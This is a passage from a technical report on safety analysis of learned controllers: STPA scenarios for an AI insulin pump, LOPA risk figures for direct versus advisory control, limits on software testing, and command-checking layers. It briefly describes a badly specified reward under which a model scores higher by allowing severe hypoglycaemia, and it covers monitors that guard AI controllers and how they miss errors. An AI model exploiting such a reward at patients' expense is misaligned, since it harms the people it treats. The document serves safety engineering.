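| Wrong time or order | The AI commands the meal dose an hour after the patient starts eating | H-2, then H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The AI keeps delivery suspended after glucose has recovered from a low | H-2 |

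For a command with a numerical value, the second type includes giving too much, giving too little, and acting in the wrong direction. For example, some systems can deliver both insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and might give insulin when the patient needs glucagon.

A hazard belongs on the list even if a safeguard already exists for it, because the safeguard may not cover every case. A pump that blocks any single dose above two units, for example, would still allow a long series of doses that were each slightly too large.

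The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe control action might happen. An AI might command insulin while glucose is falling because the sensor reads too high. Someone may have calibrated the sensor while glucose was changing quickly, and these sensors are also less accurate at low glucose, when an error matters most. Another possible cause is that the pump delivered a dose but its confirmation never reached the AI, which then underestimates the active insulin and orders more. Insulin has its strongest effect about 90 minutes after infusion and can act for up to eight hours, so the AI can send 18 more commands before the first one takes full effect. The patient may also have announced dinner and then not eaten it.

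Withheld insulin has different causes. If a patient sleeps on the sensor, the pressure can lower its glucose readings for 15 to 30 minutes, and the AI may suspend insulin the patient needs.

The analysts must also consider safe commands that the equipment does not carry out. If the tubing leaks, for example, the pump reports that it has delivered the dose, and the AI counts the leaked insulin as active. It may then hold back further doses while glucose climbs, although every command looks reasonable in the record.

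Of the steps in STPA, building scenarios depends most on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

### Causes that come with a learned model

A conventional controller could produce all of those scenarios. A learned model adds others, including those caused by inputs unlike its training data. A patient who starts taking steroids may suddenly need much more insulin than anyone in the data with similar readings. The model still produces a dose every five minutes, and the dose itself gives no sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

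The reward used in training can also omit a hazard. Suppose developers give the model one point for every five-minute reading between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L, a common target range, and nothing for other readings. Half an hour at 2.2 can leave a person unconscious, while half an hour at 10.5 does almost no harm, yet the model loses six points for either. It would therefore score higher by allowing half an hour of severe hypoglycaemia than by allowing an hour of slightly high readings.

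Drift is a gradual mismatch between the model and the conditions it works in. A patient's sensitivity to insulin can change over hours or years. If the model keeps learning during use, it changes too, and after a few months the patient is no longer using the version the manufacturer tested.

Finally, a model can be confidently wrong without having failed in any ordinary sense. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. They argue that older methods suit systems whose behaviour is mostly fixed and whose objectives engineers wrote down. An FMEA can list "model outputs wrong dose" as a failure mode, but that row covers too many situations to help much in preventing them. Barrett and colleagues instead offer analysts prompts for each part of the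 control loop. They demonstrate the prompts on AI agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency, so an analyst would have to adapt them to a pump.

A high confidence score is weak protection here, because the same training produces both the score and the dose. Evidence from outside the model, such as whether glucose fell after the last few doses, is more useful.

### From scenarios to safety constraints

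Turning an unsafe control action around gives a constraint on the controller. If the AI must not command insulin while glucose is falling and earlier doses are still active, the engineers then need to know what would make it do so. The scenarios lead to more specific constraints:

| Scenario | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| The pump's confirmation does not arrive | The AI must not command more insulin until it knows how much the pump delivered |
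| Glucose readings stop | After a set time, typically 10 to 20 minutes, the system must return to the patient's preset insulin rate and sound an alarm |
| The tubing leaks | The system must warn the patient if glucose does not respond to insulin as expected |
| The patient differs from those in the training data | The system must leave automatic mode when its inputs fall outside the tested range |
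| The reward treats a severe low like a mild high | Developers must penalise lows by severity and test for them separately |
| The model drifts | The manufacturer must track lows and highs in use and act at limits set in advance |

Some constraints conflict. When the sensor reads low, the AI should usually keep delivering insulin if the patient is lying on the sensor, but stop if glucose really has fallen. A single sensor cannot always distinguish the two situations, so rewording the constraints would not help. A second sensor might help, but Blauw and colleagues found no agreement on whether it was necessary for safety or too impractical to wear.

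### Deviations of a single dose command

A HAZOP can cover the same system by applying guide words to one command. In this table, the correct command is to infuse 0.15 units over the next five minutes.

| Deviation | One possible cause | One possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | The sensor reads above the true glucose level | Hypoglycaemia an hour or two later if the error persists |
| Too low | The patient lies on the sensor and its reading falls | Glucose rises overnight |
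| Late | Another app slows down the phone that runs the AI | Meal insulin acts after the meal's glucose has peaked, causing a low |
| Missing | The patient's body blocks the sensor's radio signal, so the AI has no reading to act on | Insulin stops and glucose climbs, unless the pump has a fallback rate |
| Frozen | The software hangs and keeps sending its last value | Insulin keeps flowing while glucose falls |
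| Repeated | The pump's confirmation does not arrive, so the AI resends the dose | The patient receives 0.30 units, which is dangerous if it happens all night |
| Wrong unit | The pump interprets 0.15 as millilitres | Standard insulin has 100 units per millilitre, so the patient receives 15 units |
| Wrong recipient | In a two-hormone system, the command reaches the glucagon pump | Glucose rises when it should fall |

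Testing the model's accuracy on stored data would reveal few of these problems, because most of them arise in the sensor, the software around the model or the connection to the pump. The table can also miss hazards, because guide words identify departures from the intended command, and sometimes the intended command is itself dangerous. For example, a normal dose just before a long run matches the design but can still cause hypoglycaemia. STPA is more likely to find that case because it requires analysts to consider the context of every command.

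### The same model as an adviser

Now suppose the model only shows a dose on the patient's phone, and the patient decides whether to inject it with an insulin pen. The patient becomes the controller, and the AI one of the patient's sources of information. Analysts may disagree about whether a suggestion counts as a command or as feedback, but according to Leveson and Thomas, mislabeling it seldom changes the results much. A late suggestion will appear in the analysis either way.

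With no link between the AI and a pump, the AI can't resend a dose, freeze the flow of insulin or send a command to the wrong pump. An insulin pen also has no tube to leak, although it can fail in other ways.

A faulty sensor, an unfamiliar patient, a badly chosen reward or drift can still produce a wrong suggestion. The patient may catch some of these errors by noticing symptoms or doing a finger-prick test, but only if they have a reason to doubt the number.

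The patient's part in the process adds new scenarios. A tired patient might misread 1.5 units as 15, or forget an injection and take it again. After a hundred good suggestions, someone may trust the next one too much and inject a full meal dose after eating half the meal. A person who has heard many false alarms might ignore a real one, which is called alarm fatigue. The patient might also reject a correct suggestion.

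STPA handles human errors the same way as software errors, with a table of unsafe control actions for the person. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) describes such an analysis for a system that helps clinicians make diagnoses. Both the AI and the clinician count as controllers. Possible causes of unsafe actions include misleading explanations and automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

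The advisory version also has to suggest fewer, larger doses, because nobody will approve one every five minutes. An error of 20% in a six-unit meal dose is 1.2 units, as much insulin as eight of the automatic system's 0.15-unit doses. An automatic system that has given slightly too much can withhold the next few doses, but the patient can't take back an injection. The advisory version therefore needs its own analysis and shouldn't be treated as the automatic version with an extra safeguard.

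### How the medical standards organise the work

ISO 14971 lets manufacturers choose how to find hazards, but requires them to look in both normal and fault conditions. This matters for AI because a model can output a wrong dose with high confidence while working normally. The manufacturer must trace each hazard through the analysis to its controls and the evidence that those controls work.

An STPA can supply much of this record, but its vocabulary differs from that of ISO 14971. A loss such as L-1 corresponds roughly to a harm. H-1, too much active insulin, is closer to a hazardous situation than to a hazard. The scenarios describe the sequence of events leading to it, and the constraints become risk controls. The manufacturer still has to estimate probability and severity, which are not part of STPA.

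ISO published its guidance on machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2, on 17 June 2026 (ISO, 2026). The guidance does not change the requirements of ISO 14971, and ISO states that it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The maker of an insulin adviser built on a language model would therefore have to work from ISO 14971 without it.

Under the more detailed final draft published by CEN (2026), the European standards committee, manufacturers should set the model's acceptance criteria at the start, so that test results cannot influence them. The team should include people who understand the training data and others who know how clinicians will use the device. When evaluating the remaining risk, the team should consider "silent" failures, which give the user no sign that anything is wrong.

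According to the draft, manufacturers should judge a risk by severity alone when nobody can estimate its probability, which can be the case for some risks from machine learning. This is cautious, but it doesn't help much in setting priorities for insulin, because so many of the scenarios could kill someone.

The published version includes a table of 15 example hazards with possible controls, and a six-level autonomy scale, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF, a testing and consulting organisation, praises the table but notes that the document rarely specifies quantities or measurement methods. For example, it lists thresholds for detecting drift as a concern but doesn't develop them. NSF also finds it unclear how the exclusion of generative AI applies to hybrid products, such as a language model that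 can only choose from a fixed list of answers.

### Comparing methods on the same system

FMEA and STPA can yield similar numbers of hazards but different lists. Sulaman and colleagues found 21 hazards in the collision-avoidance system with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Only 13 appeared in both analyses, making 30 distinct hazards in total. Different people carried out the two analyses, so some of the difference may come from the analysts rather than the methods.

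Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine whose beam rotates around the patient and identified 99 unsafe control actions. An Italian team had earlier used FMEA on the same type of machine and found 104 failure modes, 74 in preparing the treatment and 30 in delivering it. These totals don't show which method is better, because the first is a count of dangerous commands and the second is a count of steps that go wrong.

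In one example from the study, the FMEA gave "lack of attention" as the cause of treating the wrong patient. The STPA produced five scenarios, including an intercom connected to the wrong room, a last-minute schedule change and a handover between shifts. Each scenario suggests something a designer or manager could change, while "lack of attention" mostly suggests telling people to be careful. But the comparison was not a neutral test, because Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and a new analysis was compared with older published ones.

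The medical field still relies mainly on FMEA. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 62 suitable studies, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. A 2016 study applied both to the same radiosurgery process. FMEA gave 132 failure modes, and STPA gave 83 unsafe control actions with 472 scenarios. Eight of the failure modes scored as high-risk in the FMEA, but the STPA did not rank its results. A small hospital team could reasonably prefer a method with a ranking it can use to decide where to begin, even if the list is less detailed.

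*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* warns that analysts must adapt STPA to the specific task and should expect more variables than with traditional methods.

Recent studies have applied STPA to radiotherapy machines that adjust treatment to changes in the patient. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (2026) reports an analysis by four physicists experienced in hazard analysis, working with physicists and radiation therapists who used the machine. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025) describes an analysis that began before the hospital's first treatments and continued through the first year of use. The team had no experience with adaptive treatment on the machine at the start, and used what it learned during the year in the analysis. Continuing the analysis during use is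 also sensible for AI controllers, because some hazards become apparent only when people start working with the equipment.

### Why the list is never complete

No method can show that analysts have found every hazard. Leveson and Thomas call STPA's four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is an advantage because any dangerous command must fit one of them. But the proof covers only the types, not whether the analysts thought of every context, such as a patient who starts steroids, or every cause of an error.

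Results also depend on who does the work. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed an AI coding agent with STPA and two related methods. They caution that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly find different hazards. In one study from the radiotherapy review by Hindmarsh and colleagues, a team repeated its own FMEA and ranked 20 failure modes as high-risk, none of which had been in the first high-risk group. Some may have moved up only because the team had dealt with the earlier ones.

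The overlap between two analyses can be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two catches. For the collision-avoidance system, the analyses found 21 and 22 hazards, with 13 in common, which gives an estimate of 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards in total. Together they found 30. The formula assumes that the analyses were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Both analyses tend to find the obvious hazards, so the true number is probably higher than 36. A second team is still worthwhile for a dangerous system, because each hazard that only one team finds is evidence that a single analysis was not enough.

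### When to reopen the analysis

After a change to the model or the equipment, the manufacturer should return to the earliest step that the change affects, which is not always the first.

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| Retraining, new training data or a new reward | The scenarios, followed by new tests of the constraints |
| A new input, a wider output range or a different interval between commands | The control structure |
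| A new sensor, pump or type of insulin | The control structure, with particular attention to delays |
| New users or surroundings, such as children or a hospital ward | The losses and hazards |
| A change from advice to automatic control | The control structure and all the unsafe control actions |
| An incident or near miss that is not on the list | The losses and hazards, to find where the analysis missed it |

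Factories should also reopen the analysis when a robot's task, surroundings or body changes because, as Gao and colleagues note, the robot's learned skill may then fail. Fitting a longer gripper, for example, changes the body.

A full review after each update would be impractical for a model that retrains every week. The final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2 therefore recommends that, where retraining is necessary to manage risk, the manufacturer decide in advance what will trigger it and how often to check. The plan may also allow a return to an earlier version, in which case CEN's text advises checking that the return does not create new risks or increase existing ones. For example, an insulin model that was safe with last year's sensor may be unsafe with the one the patient wears now.

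## Estimating the risk when no person stands between model and machine

After listing the hazards, analysts need to estimate how often each could end in harm. Process plants often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies that by the probability that each protection layer fails to stop it. An operator who reviews a model's recommendations can count as one of those layers. Connecting the model directly to the equipment removes that layer, and analysts can use LOPA to estimate roughly how much more often harm would occur.

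### The calculation and the SIL bands

Chemical companies developed LOPA in the 1990s. Each calculation follows one chain of events, from an initiating event, such as a bad setpoint, to one harmful outcome:

F = f × P₁ × P₂ × …

Here f is the number of initiating events per year. Each P is a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protection layer does not work when needed. F is the number of dangerous events per year, which the company compares with the frequency it has decided to tolerate.

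*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that some analysts multiply two frequencies, which gives a meaningless answer in events per year squared. Bridges and Dowell, who were among the originators of LOPA, call independence its most important rule. A protection layer does not count if the initiating event can disable it or if it shares a weakness with another layer.

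When a layer is an automatic safety function, engineers grade it by safety integrity level (SIL). Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the bands from IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process plants:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
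| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) suits a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, while an hourly failure rate suits one that works continuously to keep equipment safe, such as a speed limiter on a machine. IEC 61511 defines "low demand" as at most one demand a year. A function that acts only on demand, but more than once a year, is in high-demand mode. The standard allows either measure for this mode but gives no guidance on choosing between them.

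Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* explains that process plants mostly have low-demand safety functions because a separate control system keeps production stable. Machinery and railway signalling mostly have high-demand or continuous safety functions. An AI controller that makes frequent mistakes can push a process plant's safety functions into high-demand mode.

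### Advice and control compared

The figures in this example are illustrative. A model recommends a cooling setpoint ten times a day for a reactor whose contents give off heat. One in 1,000 of its recommendations would let the reaction overheat, so it makes 3.65 hazardous recommendations a year. An operator misses 1 in 10 of them, and an automatic trip, which stops the feed when the temperature gets too high, fails 1 time in 100.

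| Arrangement | Hazardous outputs a year | Operator misses | Trip fails | Dangerous events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, ten a day | 3.65 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.00365 (one in 274 years) |
| Direct control, ten a day | 3.65 | No operator | 1 in 100 | 0.0365 (one in 27 years) |
| Direct control, one a minute | 526 | No operator | 1 in 100 | 5.3 |

Removing the operator multiplies the risk estimate by ten. Sending a command every minute multiplies it by another 144, even though the model's accuracy is unchanged. The difference in risk between advice and direct control depends entirely on the share of hazardous recommendations the operator misses, which analysts should estimate from experiments with people doing similar work. If the operator missed half of them, the risk estimate for direct control would be only twice that for advice.

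### Too many demands on the trip

When the model only advises, the operator stops nine out of ten hazardous recommendations, so there is about one demand on the trip every three years. Under direct control there are 3.65 demands a year, and simple multiplication no longer gives the right answer.

Many trips fail silently. A valve sticks, and nobody knows until the next test or demand. If such faults arise λ times a year and engineers test the trip every T years, each fault lasts T/2 years on average, so the PFD, the fraction of time the trip is out of action, is λT/2. With a PFD of 0.01 and a yearly test, λ is 0.02 a year.

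Each hidden fault can cause only one dangerous event, provided that someone repairs the trip after the event. Dangerous events therefore cannot exceed 0.02 a year, however many demands there are. Bridges and colleagues recommend this correction when demands are more than twice as frequent as tests. It reduces both the 0.0365 for direct control and the 5.3 to at most 0.02.

The correction is safe to use only if hidden faults are the only way the trip can fail. If the trip is also too slow whenever a bad setpoint arrives while the reactor is unusually full, every demand carries a fresh risk, and the true figure could be close to 5.3. A trip that acts 526 times a year also stops production more than once a day. Valves wear out, every restart has its own dangers, and staff tired of stoppages may bypass the trip.

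The choice of measure can also change what a company has to buy. Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a flare system, which burns off gas released from a plant. The tolerable frequency is one dangerous event in 10,000 years. If engineers use PFD, an increase from 2 to 20 demands a year raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 and the number of tests from about 4 a year to 36. If they use the hourly rate, the requirement does not depend on the number of demands. The white paper suggests counting successful responses to real demands as tests, which would reduce wear on the equipment.

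### Errors that come in runs

The calculation treats the 526 hazardous commands as independent events, but a learned model's errors tend to cluster. A model that misjudges an unfamiliar raw material will probably misjudge it again a minute later, and may keep doing so until the batch is finished.

Suppose the reactor takes 20 minutes to overheat, so one wrong command followed by a correct one does almost nothing. If errors were independent, the chance of any given 20 consecutive commands all being wrong would be 1 in 10⁶⁰, and the reactor would be safe even without a trip. But the same 526 wrong commands could also come in five episodes of about 105 minutes each, which would place only five demands on the trip, all of them dangerous. Analysts should therefore count episodes long enough to cause harm, which a model's average error rate does not reveal.

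Runs of errors also make the operator a weaker protection layer. An operator who accepted a plausible but wrong setpoint in the morning will probably accept a similar one in the afternoon, so the 1-in-10 chance of a miss is not independent for each recommendation.

### Layers that share a cause

If the trip reads the same temperature sensor as the model, one fault can defeat both. A sensor that reads too low makes the model recommend too little cooling and gives the trip a normal reading, so the trip doesn't activate. Suppose 1 in 20 hazardous commands has this cause. At ten commands a day, these alone would lead to about 0.18 dangerous events a year, five times the original total for direct control. A more reliable valve in the trip would not prevent these events.

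In its guidance on LOPA, the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) notes that an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor is not an independent layer either, and that the regulator would not accept credit for that operator. The advisory reactor would then lose the operator's factor of ten, unless the operator had a separate thermometer. When layers are not independent, Bridges and colleagues advise using a fault tree or an event tree, which can show the shared sensor explicitly.

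They also warn against counting only hardware failures in a layer. Studies at several companies found a PFD of between 0.001 and 0.02 for a pressure relief valve. But the probability that someone had left a nearby isolation valve closed, which makes the relief valve useless, was between 0.01 and 0.04. A trip can also fail because a technician bypasses it for maintenance and forgets to reconnect it.

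### How far to trust the result

Bridges and colleagues say that any factor in a LOPA can be about ten times too high or too low. The errors may not cancel out, because the same managers and maintenance staff influence all the layers. They compare this with nuclear power, where safety studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. By their count there have been eight in about 9,000 reactor-years, roughly a thousand times the predicted rate. The count is rough, and three of the eight are unpublished, but leaving those out does not change the conclusion much.

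Bridges and colleagues consider calculated risks below one event in 10,000 years meaningless, and they advise trusting comparisons between designs more than the numbers. For the reactor, the comparison is useful for showing that direct control needs something to replace the operator, but the calculated frequency of 0.00365 per year would be a poor basis for claiming that the plant is safe for 274 years.

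### What failure-free testing can support

LOPA also needs an error rate for the model, and the obvious way to get one is to test the model. Suppose a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If its failure rate is p per hour and the hours are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

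The same rule works for individual outputs. It takes 3,000 outputs without a hazardous one to support an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Collecting them takes 300 days at ten a day, but only 50 hours at one a minute. The reactor may use a single batch of raw material in those 50 hours, in which case the outputs would be far from independent and the evidence much weaker than their number suggests.

Testing in real time cannot establish very low failure rates. To support a rate of one failure per 10 million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for continuous functions, a system would have to run without failure for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. A hundred identical plants would need 34 years, and a significant change to the model would restart the count.

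*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that testing aerospace software for long enough to confirm a very low failure rate is impractical. If the software exactly meets a target failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

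The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. On that trend, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take about 340,000 years. Another way is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by vote, but the teams may make the same mistakes, and no practical experiment can rule this out at such low failure rates.

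Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to their target would take 1.3 years for a system that gets one input a day, but 1,900 years for one that gets an input every minute. The reactor has an easier target of 1 in 10 million per hour. If the model makes ten recommendations a day, meeting that target takes 12.5 million tests without a failure, or about two weeks at the same speed. If it makes one a minute, it takes 1.8 billion tests and almost six years. A slow advisory model is therefore much easier to test than a fast controller, provided there is a way to judge whether each of the 12.5 million answers is right.

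According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), other evidence, such as a development process that has worked for similar products, adds only modestly to the confidence gained from a clean test record. Even if engineers built an extremely reliable system, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time. A clean record proves little by itself. By Bayes' theorem, for someone who starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another, a year without failure gives only an even chance of a second one.

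### Replies to the testing problem

Faster computers can now run far more tests in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has shifted the limits of testing. They also deny having set a fixed limit such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which others had attributed to them. With so many tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the criteria for a correct answer can be trusted. If a simulator underestimates how fast the reactor heats up, the same mistake will affect every test, even if a billion of them pass.

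*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

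Conservative Bayesian methods need only one modest statement of prior belief about a system, and they assume the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a trip's software fails no more than 1 time in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that it always fails, so the assessor must assume a PFD of about 0.01. A thousand independent tests without a failure almost eliminate that possibility, and the figure falls to about 0.0001. Without prior knowledge, the same tests would support a PFD no better than 0.003. The weak point is the 99%, which has to come from evidence such as a proof or a thorough review. Such evidence is realistic for a few hundred lines of trip logic, but much harder to get for a neural network.

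A related argument applies to a complex channel paired with one simple enough that it might contain no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains why the probability that both fail on a demand is at most the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If the reactor model errs 1 time in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the trip's software contains any fault, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000 per command, or 0.0365 a year. This matches the earlier figure, but the calculation does not assume that the two channels fail independently. The risk of hardware failures in the trip must be added.

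These replies mostly rely on proving the safety of something simpler than the AI. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this in 1993, when guidance for the UK nuclear industry allowed no claim better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component in a car with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify to a lower integrity level. That lower level is hard to justify if nobody knows how reliable the AI is, because the monitor must then provide all the protection.

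### Can a learned model have a failure rate?

Engineers disagree about whether to include the model's error rate in the calculation. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that methods based on random hardware failures are unsuitable for AI. Engineers can measure the rate at which pumps wear out by observing many similar ones, but software fails systematically, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure until someone changes the design. Engineers can learn little about the underlying flaw from an average failure rate, so Khlaaf recommends methods that examine the whole system and the conditions in which it will work.

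Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, agrees that a trained model is systematic but still gives it a failure probability. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. The inputs, however, arrive with certain frequencies, so

probability of failure = sum of Pr(x) over all inputs x for which the model is wrong.

Butler and Finelli had reasoned the same way about ordinary software. They argued that no one could measure a failure rate as low as an aircraft requires, though they did not deny that such a rate exists.

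Suppose the reactor model is wrong when, and only when, the raw material contains a certain impurity. If 1 delivery in 1,000 contains it, the model fails on 1 delivery in 1,000. If the plant switches to a supplier whose deliveries contain the impurity 1 time in 10, the failure rate rises to 1 in 10, although the model has not changed. A vendor therefore cannot state a failure rate for the model alone. The rate also depends on the plant, and it holds only while conditions there stay the same.

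This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. Khlaaf's own example of a risk assessment gives a language model's biased output a likelihood of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and Pai's method requires a careful description of the operating conditions, which Khlaaf also wants. Pai's method is most convincing for modest targets. In Pai's example, a system warns pilots of no-entry signs on the ground, and its sign detector is allowed to fail with a probability of 2 in 10,000. About 15,000 independent trials without a failure could support that. The target is modest because the pilots also watch for the signs, and a system that controls equipment on its own has no such help.

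An intermediate position is to keep revising the estimate during use. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) compare incoming data with the training data and feed the difference into a network of probabilities for the whole system. At the reactor, the comparison might reveal the new supplier's material before it caused an accident. But it would not detect the model's errors on inputs that resemble the training data.

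The standards have not settled how to estimate this risk. According to ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, which existing standards do not fully cover. The report's planned successor will also cover conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, under the scope published by DIN, the German standards body. The successor's part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

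### Working without a probability

Under the draft medical guidance on machine learning, analysts judge risk by severity when they cannot estimate a probability. Aviation does the same for software. The worse the possible effect of a failure, the more rigorous the development process must be, and analysts do not assign the software a failure rate. Pai expects regulators to require both a development level and a numerical target for learned components.

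The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which Khlaaf recommends as a starting point, combines the severity of a hazard with how much control the software has over it. Software that controls dangerous equipment by itself needs the most rigorous work. Software that only informs an operator usually needs less, unless the operator must act on the information at once. Analysts can therefore use the standard to compare advice with control without guessing how often the operator or the model will be wrong.

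Severity alone cannot show whether the finished plant is safe enough. But the correction for frequent demands lets us estimate the risk without knowing the model's error rate. If the trip can stop every hazardous command, dangerous events cannot happen more often than the trip fails, however often the model errs. Suppose the company tolerates one dangerous event in 10,000 years. The trip may then fail dangerously at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which requires SIL 3. With an independent relief valve that fails 1 time in 100, SIL 1 is enough. If the relief valve has isolation valves that someone could leave closed, Bridges and colleagues would assume it fails 1 time in 10 until the site proved otherwise, and the trip would need SIL 2.

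This approach works only if the equipment has a safe state. The reactor can stop its feed and cool down. An insulin pump has no safe state, because a long cut-off also harms the patient. The model's error rate therefore still matters for the pump, because each cut-off adds to the time without treatment.

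## Checking commands that people do not read

Software can check a command on its way from the model to the equipment, even when commands arrive too fast for anyone to read. Engineers usually put several checks in a row because each one catches different errors.

An infusion pump example, with illustrative figures, shows what each check does. A model controls the propofol sedation of a 70 kg patient who is breathing without a ventilator. The drug's concentration is 10 milligrams per millilitre, and the right rate is 200 milligrams an hour, or 20 millilitres an hour. Because of a unit error, the pump receives a command for 200 millilitres an hour, ten times the intended rate, which could stop the patient's breathing within minutes.

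### A restricted vocabulary

Engineers can define a short list of actions that the model may request, with a type and a unit for every field, and reject everything else. A pump's list might contain "set rate", "pause" and "resume", but nothing that silences an alarm. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate for power-grid commands that accepts only four: change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut part of the demand, or do nothing.

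A restricted vocabulary catches invented actions, missing fields and numbers without units. If the model sends "200 mg/h" for a drug at 10 mg/mL, the pump can convert it correctly to 20 mL/h. But software may mislabel the number as "200 mL/h" before it reaches the pump, and the vocabulary check would accept that command because it has the right form.

The receiver should also reject fields it does not use. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sender that requests reduced speed as a fallback. If the receiver ignored that field, the machine would carry out the original command instead.

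A well-formed command can still be unsafe. In a simulated grid, Rafy set up a random source to propose mostly unsafe actions, and it produced 421 unsafe actions in 500 attempts. A check of types and number ranges let all 421 through. Every command was well formed by design, so the test shows what such a check can miss, but not how often a real model would produce these commands.

### Limits on value, change and total

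The pump can have a maximum rate for each drug. With a limit of 40 mL/h for propofol, the pump would reject the command for 200 mL/h. A single limit for the whole pump would not help, because the same pump may have to deliver other fluids much faster.

A limit on how fast the rate can change, such as 10% every five minutes, would also stop a jump from 20 to 200 mL/h. It doesn't work for the first command after a restart, because there is no earlier rate to compare. It also allows a slow climb, since seven steps of 10% would almost double the rate without exceeding 40 mL/h.

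A limit on the total amount delivered catches slow increases. Suppose the pump may give no more than 300 milligrams in any hour. If the faulty command came at the start of the infusion and got past the other limits, the hourly limit would stop the pump after nine minutes. By then the patient would have received an hour and a half's worth of the drug.

These limits work best as ordinary code outside the model. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, asked a small language model, Mistral 7B, to judge 35 out-of-range commands to industrial controllers. It rejected 8 when it was given only the text and 32 when it was also given the rules. A comparison of two numbers would have rejected all 35.

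### Checks against the present state

The same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at the next. Taukoor and colleagues give the example of a command that sets a machine to 100 revolutions a minute. The machine may run at that speed if its light curtain (a row of beams that detects a person) is clear, but must stay still if someone has broken a beam.

One test used 15 pairs of cases in which the command was identical but the right answers were opposite. A checker that sees only the command cannot reliably get both answers right, however capable it is. Four small language models that also received the machine's state solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the pairs. The best models of 2026 might do better. A short program that applied the rules solved all 15, but the same rules had defined the right answers.

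The check must also use the state at the moment the equipment acts. D'Agati and colleagues simulated a production line that an operator pauses, perhaps to clear a jam, just after the model has sent a command. The checking software's copy of the line's state lagged slightly behind the controller's, so 567 of 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line. The researchers timed the pauses to expose this gap, so this would happen far less often in a real plant. When the controller itself made the check, in the same 10-millisecond cycle as the action, none of the 1,100 commands took effect on a paused line.

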